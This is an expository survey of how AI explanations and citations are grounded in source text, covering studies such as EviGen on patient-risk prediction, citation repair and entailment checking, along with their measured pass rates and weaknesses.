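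Participants finished the task faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, and their accuracy was similar. Written explanations also saved time, but participants who read them accepted more of the wrong details. A search program had chosen the paragraphs by how many words they shared with the detail in question, even when the detail was wrong. So genuine passages selected to match an error didn't make people much worse at spotting it, at least for facts that a paragraph can contradict. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may lead to better judgments of more complex answers.

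The experiment was somewhat unfair to free-text explanations. The researchers told the model to justify every detail, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why a detail was wrong instead. A model asked to assess each detail impartially might have misled people less. But a classifier that explains its own label is in a similar position to the model in the experiment, because it has already given its answer.

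Free text can also persuade people when the right label is open to interpretation. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, center or right before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's label matched the publisher's known leaning. Detailed explanations roughly tripled the odds that people changed their answer, compared with brief ones. If 10% had switched after a brief explanation, tripled odds would mean 25% after a detailed one. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a left-leaning publisher can print a balanced article. The study didn't test extracts, which might be less persuasive but would also struggle to convey an article's slant.

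In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but participants chose whether to check, so reading the sources may have made them doubtful, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

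*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found a more encouraging result for claims about data, where citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate than they did with no explanation. For incorrect claims, citations also worked better than showing the program code. The paper suggests this was because each citation opened a small window with the steps and results of the analysis, which people found easier to read than code. Printing the cited sentence beside a classifier's label makes the evidence even easier to reach, but readers will also need the rest of the text when the label depends on it, as in the film review.

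## Free-text explanations built on selected sentences

Some developers try to combine the two forms by building systems that select evidence first and then write an explanation from it, citing the evidence for each claim. For the hotel review, such a system might select sentence 4 and write "The air conditioning was noisy and nobody repaired it [4], so the guest was dissatisfied." A program can confirm that sentence 4 exists, as VeriTrail does with its IDs.

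The system can still invent things when it selects sentences, paraphrases them or draws inferences from them. It might select the complaint and leave out a later sentence that withdraws it. It might paraphrase "nobody came to fix it" as "the staff refused to fix it", or infer from the noise that the guest will never return. Citing the source sentence prevents none of these errors, but readers can see which sentence to compare with the claim.

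Just asking a model to write its evidence before its explanation seems to change little. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) compared the two orders and found that the selected passages had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.87, meaning that on average 87% of the passages selected in either order were selected in both. According to the paper, this is because the whole prompt influences the choice of evidence before the model writes anything. To ensure that an explanation draws only on the selected evidence, software has to run a separate writing step and withhold the rest of the source.

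### Two earlier designs

Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, trained a system called RExC to produce both extractive and free-text explanations. In one example, it must decide whether a sentence about men in a bicycle race implies that people are riding bikes. It selects "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes". A separate model then generates the common-sense facts "bicycle race requires bikes" and "men are people". RExC picks the relevant facts, writes an explanation and predicts the label.

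The generated facts can supply a premise missing from the text. But they come from another generative model, so they may be false, and the input contains nothing to check them against. A fixed database would be easier to audit, but when the researchers tried one, it returned nothing for 23% of the natural language inference examples.

RExC's extraction step seems to improve its explanations. People judged 250 explanations of correct labels per dataset. Without extraction, the share they considered fully justified fell from 93.9% to 83.2% for natural language inference and from 74.3% to 45.2% for common-sense questions. However, the parts of RExC that write the explanation and predict the label also receive the full input, so they can use words that the system didn't select.

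Majumder and colleagues also deleted the selected words and retrained the model. On natural language inference, accuracy fell by 45 points, compared with 11 when they deleted random words instead. Because they retrained the model, the drop shows that the selected words were informative for the task, but not that the original model relied on them.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that selects source passages before writing summaries or answers to questions. Google's Gemini model copied relevant passages from the sources, and a program dropped any that it couldn't find there. Gemini then sorted the remaining passages into one group per planned sentence and wrote the sentences from these groups. The table compares this method with ALCE, an earlier method that cites whole documents while writing. People judged whether the citations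 fully supported each sentence.

| Task | Fully supported, ALCE → selection first | Time to check, ALCE → selection first |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 87.6% → 94.4% | 59 → 35 seconds |
| Summarizing several documents | 89.3% → 79.9% | 47 → 22 seconds |

Selection first faced a harder test than ALCE because its citations were much shorter, and a short passage is less likely than a whole document to contain support for a sentence. In the question-answering task, its citations averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for ALCE. Of the 109 sentences that people judged unsupported, about 63 had no support in the evidence they cited. The other 42% or so had partial support, and the missing details often appeared right beside the selected passage. Gemini could copy those details because it still received the full documents, with the selected passages highlighted. A stricter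 design would have given it only the passages.

### EviGen, step by step

*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to patient records. Its system, EviGen, estimates the risk that a patient will die within a year of their last hospital discharge, or that a child will be diagnosed with autism or ADHD. The mortality records average about 15,000 tokens. The children's records stop at 18 months for autism and three years for ADHD, but average over 100,000 tokens.

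EviGen splits the clinical notes into passages of 200 tokens and turns each passage and each diagnosis code into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also learns 8 or 12 query vectors, depending on the task, from patients whose outcomes are known. It activates the queries that suit a patient, and each one retrieves the four most similar passages or codes. A small network predicts the risk from them. Because training rewards accurate predictions, the queries learn to retrieve text that helps predict the outcome, without anyone listing the risk factors.

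A method called Integrated Gradients then estimates how much each retrieved passage contributed. It moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline x′ to its actual value x and adds up how strongly the prediction f responds along the way. For one number xᵢ in the input, the contribution is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A positive score means the passage raised the predicted risk. All the text selected so far is real, but five short passages can easily omit a correction elsewhere in a long record.

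A language model then receives the predicted risk and the highest-scoring passages with their scores. For each passage, it writes a summary, gives a verbatim quotation with the note's ID, and explains why the quotation is relevant to the risk. It ends with a short synthesis. Each score applies to a whole passage, so the words the model quotes may not be the ones that affected the prediction.

The prompt also requires each reason to agree with the sign of the score, so the model has to supply a plausible reason whether or not it has evidence for one. If a passage raised the predicted risk, the model has to explain why, even if the small network had learned an accidental pattern. For template wording, the prompt has the model treat the passage as a sign of the patient's engagement with healthcare.

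A paraphrase of a selected sentence can still contain invented details, as in one printed example from EviGen. EviGen predicts an 88% risk of death, and its first summary mentions "declining exercise tolerance", but the quotation covers only the patient's weight, which has varied between 153 and 162 pounds. The accompanying reason then describes the decline as a possible sign of worsening heart failure. EviGen's final component, a verifier that checks each step of the explanation, flagged this as a possible hallucination.

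The other four summaries also go beyond their quotations, and the verifier passed them. One names atrial fibrillation, but its quotation mentions only a pacemaker and a blood thinner. Another gives the stage of the patient's kidney disease, but its quotation contains only creatinine levels. These diagnoses may well appear elsewhere in the notes, but a reader who has only the quotation can't distinguish them from the exercise claim.

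The inference drawn from a quotation can also be weak. In one quotation, the hospital stopped the patient's usual insulin and used a sliding scale, which is common during a hospital stay. According to the explanation, this may indicate poor blood sugar control, although the quotation contains no blood sugar level.

### What EviGen's checks found

Li and colleagues tested each explanation for source grounding and reasoning consistency. For source grounding, a program checked that each note ID existed and that the quotation matched the note with a similarity of at least 90 out of 100. This threshold allows small copying errors, but a quotation with an inserted "not" can also pass, as with the similarity scores described earlier.

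To check reasoning consistency, GPT-4o read the explanation without the patient's record. It judged whether each reason followed from its quotation and added no new facts, and whether the synthesis followed from the five reasons and used nothing else. This makes 22 checks per explanation, and an explanation had to pass them all. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed with the full record, with ordinary retrieval, and with EviGen.

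| Model | Mortality | Autism | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 → 13.7 → 58.8 | 1.0 → 12.5 → 41.9 | 0.4 → 14.2 → 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.0 → 53.7 → 56.3 | 33.4 → 64.0 → 64.6 | 21.9 → 53.0 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.8 → 43.2 → 52.5 | 6.0 → 46.0 → 48.1 | 3.3 → 47.4 → 59.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 → 32.0 → 64.6 | 17.8 → 55.8 → 68.3 | 8.2 → 68.7 → 60.8 |

EviGen helped the smallest model most. On mortality, it raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations that passed from 6.1% to 58.8%. Across all models and tasks, between 32% and 73% of EviGen's explanations still failed. An explanation had to pass all 22 checks, so even a small error rate per check made many explanations fail. If every check had the same independent chance of passing, a 58.8% pass rate for explanations would mean that about 97.6% of individual checks passed, compared with 88% for a 6.1% pass rate.

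Most of the improvement came from better quotations. For Llama 3.1 8B on mortality, the share of explanations that passed the source grounding check rose from 9.0% with the full record to 72.6% with EviGen. On ADHD, only 38.0% of its explanations with valid quotations also passed the reasoning check, about the same as with ordinary retrieval (40.4%). Accurate quotations evidently didn't stop the model from adding facts or drawing poor conclusions.

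The benefit for larger models is less clear. EviGen improved on ordinary retrieval by only 2.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B on mortality, and it did worse for GPT-4o-mini on ADHD. In a further experiment on mortality, the researchers gave every model five passages and varied how the system chose them and whether the model used EviGen's format, which ties each reason to one scored passage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the pass rate was 34.1% with neither EviGen's passages nor its format, 46.6% with the passages alone, 48.0% with the format alone and 58.8% with both. For the 70B model, the rate rose from 27.6% with neither to 56.3% with both, but that model had scored 53.7% with ordinary retrieval, so most of its gain only made up for a worse starting point.

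GPT-4o may also have been too lenient. It was instructed to count a diagnosis missing from the quotation as a new fact, and by that standard all five factors in the printed example should fail. If the example is typical, the true pass rates are lower than reported. The researchers don't report comparing GPT-4o's judgments with a doctor's. Six of seven medical students preferred EviGen's explanations, but the students couldn't see the patients' records.

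Li and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" if it passes all 22 checks, which test for invented text and unsupported reasons. The checks can't show what the prediction relied on, because the language model is explaining a number that another network computed.

A separate test gives some evidence about whether EviGen's network relies on the highest-scoring passages. When predicting mortality from only the top five, the network had an AUC of 0.868, almost the same as its usual 0.871. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived.) With five passages chosen by ordinary search, its AUC was 0.661.

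The selected passages are therefore nearly sufficient for the network's ranking of patients. They also helped four language models that were not used to select them. But a selector that leans toward predicting death and picks the most alarming passages would produce the same result. Jacovi and Goldberg call this problem a dominant selector. Deleting the five passages and rerunning the whole system would test more directly whether it relies on them.

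### Adding or repairing citations after writing

A system can also write its text first and look for evidence afterwards. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* compares this with three methods in which a model writes a document ID and a quotation immediately after each claim. The prompted version relies only on instructions to the model. In the constrained version, software restricts each token of the quotation to what the document contains. In the version the paper calls "posthoc", the model still writes a quotation beside each claim, and a program then replaces inexact quotations with the closest passage in the cited document.

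In one case, a model quotes "culturally responsive" where the document has "culturally responsible". Constrained decoding would reject the quotation at that word and make the model start again, while the repair program finds the intended sentence.

Repair can also hide an error, because it accepts any passage whose words have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7 with the source sentence. For example, a model might claim that the hotel had fixed the air conditioning and misquote sentence 4 as "somebody came to fix it". The two versions of the sentence share 11 of their 13 distinct words, a similarity of 0.85, so the program would print the real sentence beside a claim that it contradicts.

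The table gives evidence F1, then a score for how similar in meaning each claim is to its citation, both out of 100. ASQA contains general questions, ExpertQA specialist ones, and BioASQ biomedical ones.

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 12.8 / 56.6 | 6.2 / 64.9 | 5.6 / 64.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, constrained | 55.1 / 51.6 | 17.4 / 53.5 | 27.2 / 53.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, repaired | 61.9 / 52.2 | 24.2 / 56.8 | 28.4 / 56.8 |
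| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 12.4 / 63.6 | 28.8 / 69.4 | 16.0 / 69.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, constrained | 30.0 / 72.2 | 20.8 / 76.1 | 27.3 / 68.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, repaired | 41.8 / 73.5 | 20.9 / 71.9 | 30.1 / 69.0 |
| Sources found after writing | 75.1 / 42.9 | 16.8 / 57.3 | 32.7 / 42.4 |

The paper concludes that constraining or repairing citations identifies the evidence better but weakens the match between claim and citation. Qwen's results fit this conclusion on all three datasets. With Gemma, however, the match improved on two datasets and barely changed on the third, and evidence F1 fell on BioASQ. The researchers caution that a model that writes a claim and a quotation together is likely to make them similar whether or not the source supports the claim. When GPT-5.4 judged support directly, it rated the repaired citations highest.

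On ASQA, the system declined to answer 57% of the questions with constrained decoding and 42% with repair, after repeatedly failing to produce a valid citation. With prompting, it declined 0.2%. If the scores leave out these refusals, part of the improvement comes from skipping hard questions.

The yes-or-no questions come closest to classification. On BioASQ, models included a citation in only 36% of these answers with prompting, but in over 90% with repair or constrained decoding. The F1 score for the answers fell from 81.8 with prompting to 69.5 with repair and 63.9 with constrained decoding. The paper attributes prompting's higher score to its missing citations. Leaving out a citation makes an answer hard to check but doesn't make it correct, so repair and constrained decoding do seem to have made the answers worse.

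Searching for sources after writing gave the best evidence F1 on ASQA but the weakest match between claims and citations on ASQA and ExpertQA. The program can apparently find a passage that answers the question even when the model has written something else. Worledge and colleagues likewise found less support for GPT-4's answers when the search for sources came after the writing. Selecting sources first therefore seems to keep claims closer to their evidence, although none of these studies had a classifier explain the same labels both ways. Searching afterwards also makes a classifier's explanation a post-rationalization by design.

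### Checking each claim for entailment

An entailment check tests whether the cited text implies the claim. A program splits the explanation into sentences or smaller claims and gives each one, with its cited passages, to a model trained on natural language inference. The model estimates the probability that the passages imply the claim, and the program accepts the claim if this exceeds a threshold τ. For n claims s₁ to sₙ with cited passages C₁ to Cₙ, the score is the share accepted:

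support = (1/n) × number of claims for which P(Cᵢ implies sᵢ) ≥ τ

Slobodkin and colleagues ran such a check alongside their human evaluation. On question answering, the automatic check accepted 49.8% of ALCE's sentences, while people accepted 87.6%. For selection first, the figures were 89.3% and 94.4%. Selection first therefore led by about 40 points on the automatic check but only about 7 in the human evaluation.

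ALCE's long citations may have made the entailment model less accurate. Another cause is that 26.9% of ALCE's sentences had no citation. The human evaluation seems to have left those sentences out, because it scored the same answers above 73.1%, the highest score possible if they had counted as unsupported.

A strict check can also reject a good explanation. The sentence about warfarin and ibuprofen doesn't imply a bleeding risk without a medical premise that the text leaves out. If the entailment model learned that premise in training, it may accept the claim, but it could also rely on a false premise. A claim can also follow from its cited passage even if the system left out a sentence that retracts the claim. Whether the accepted claims justify the label needs a separate check, for instance one that tests the claim "the guest's overall opinion is negative".

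Even a fairly accurate check can raise mostly false alarms when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a check flags 80% of them but also flags 10% of the supported claims. It flags 40 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones, so about 70% of its warnings are wrong.

EviGen's verifier is a related check, and its results show that tests on artificial errors can be misleading. Li and colleagues trained it on explanations that GPT-4o-mini had deliberately corrupted, and it distinguished corrupted steps from clean ones with an AUC of 0.978. It then ranked ten naturally written explanations for each of 300 patients. GPT-4o's reasoning check passed 42.3% of the explanations that the verifier ranked last and 56.7% of those it ranked first, with no steady trend in between. Discarding the lowest-ranked explanation would remove some bad ones, but many of the top-ranked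 explanations also failed.
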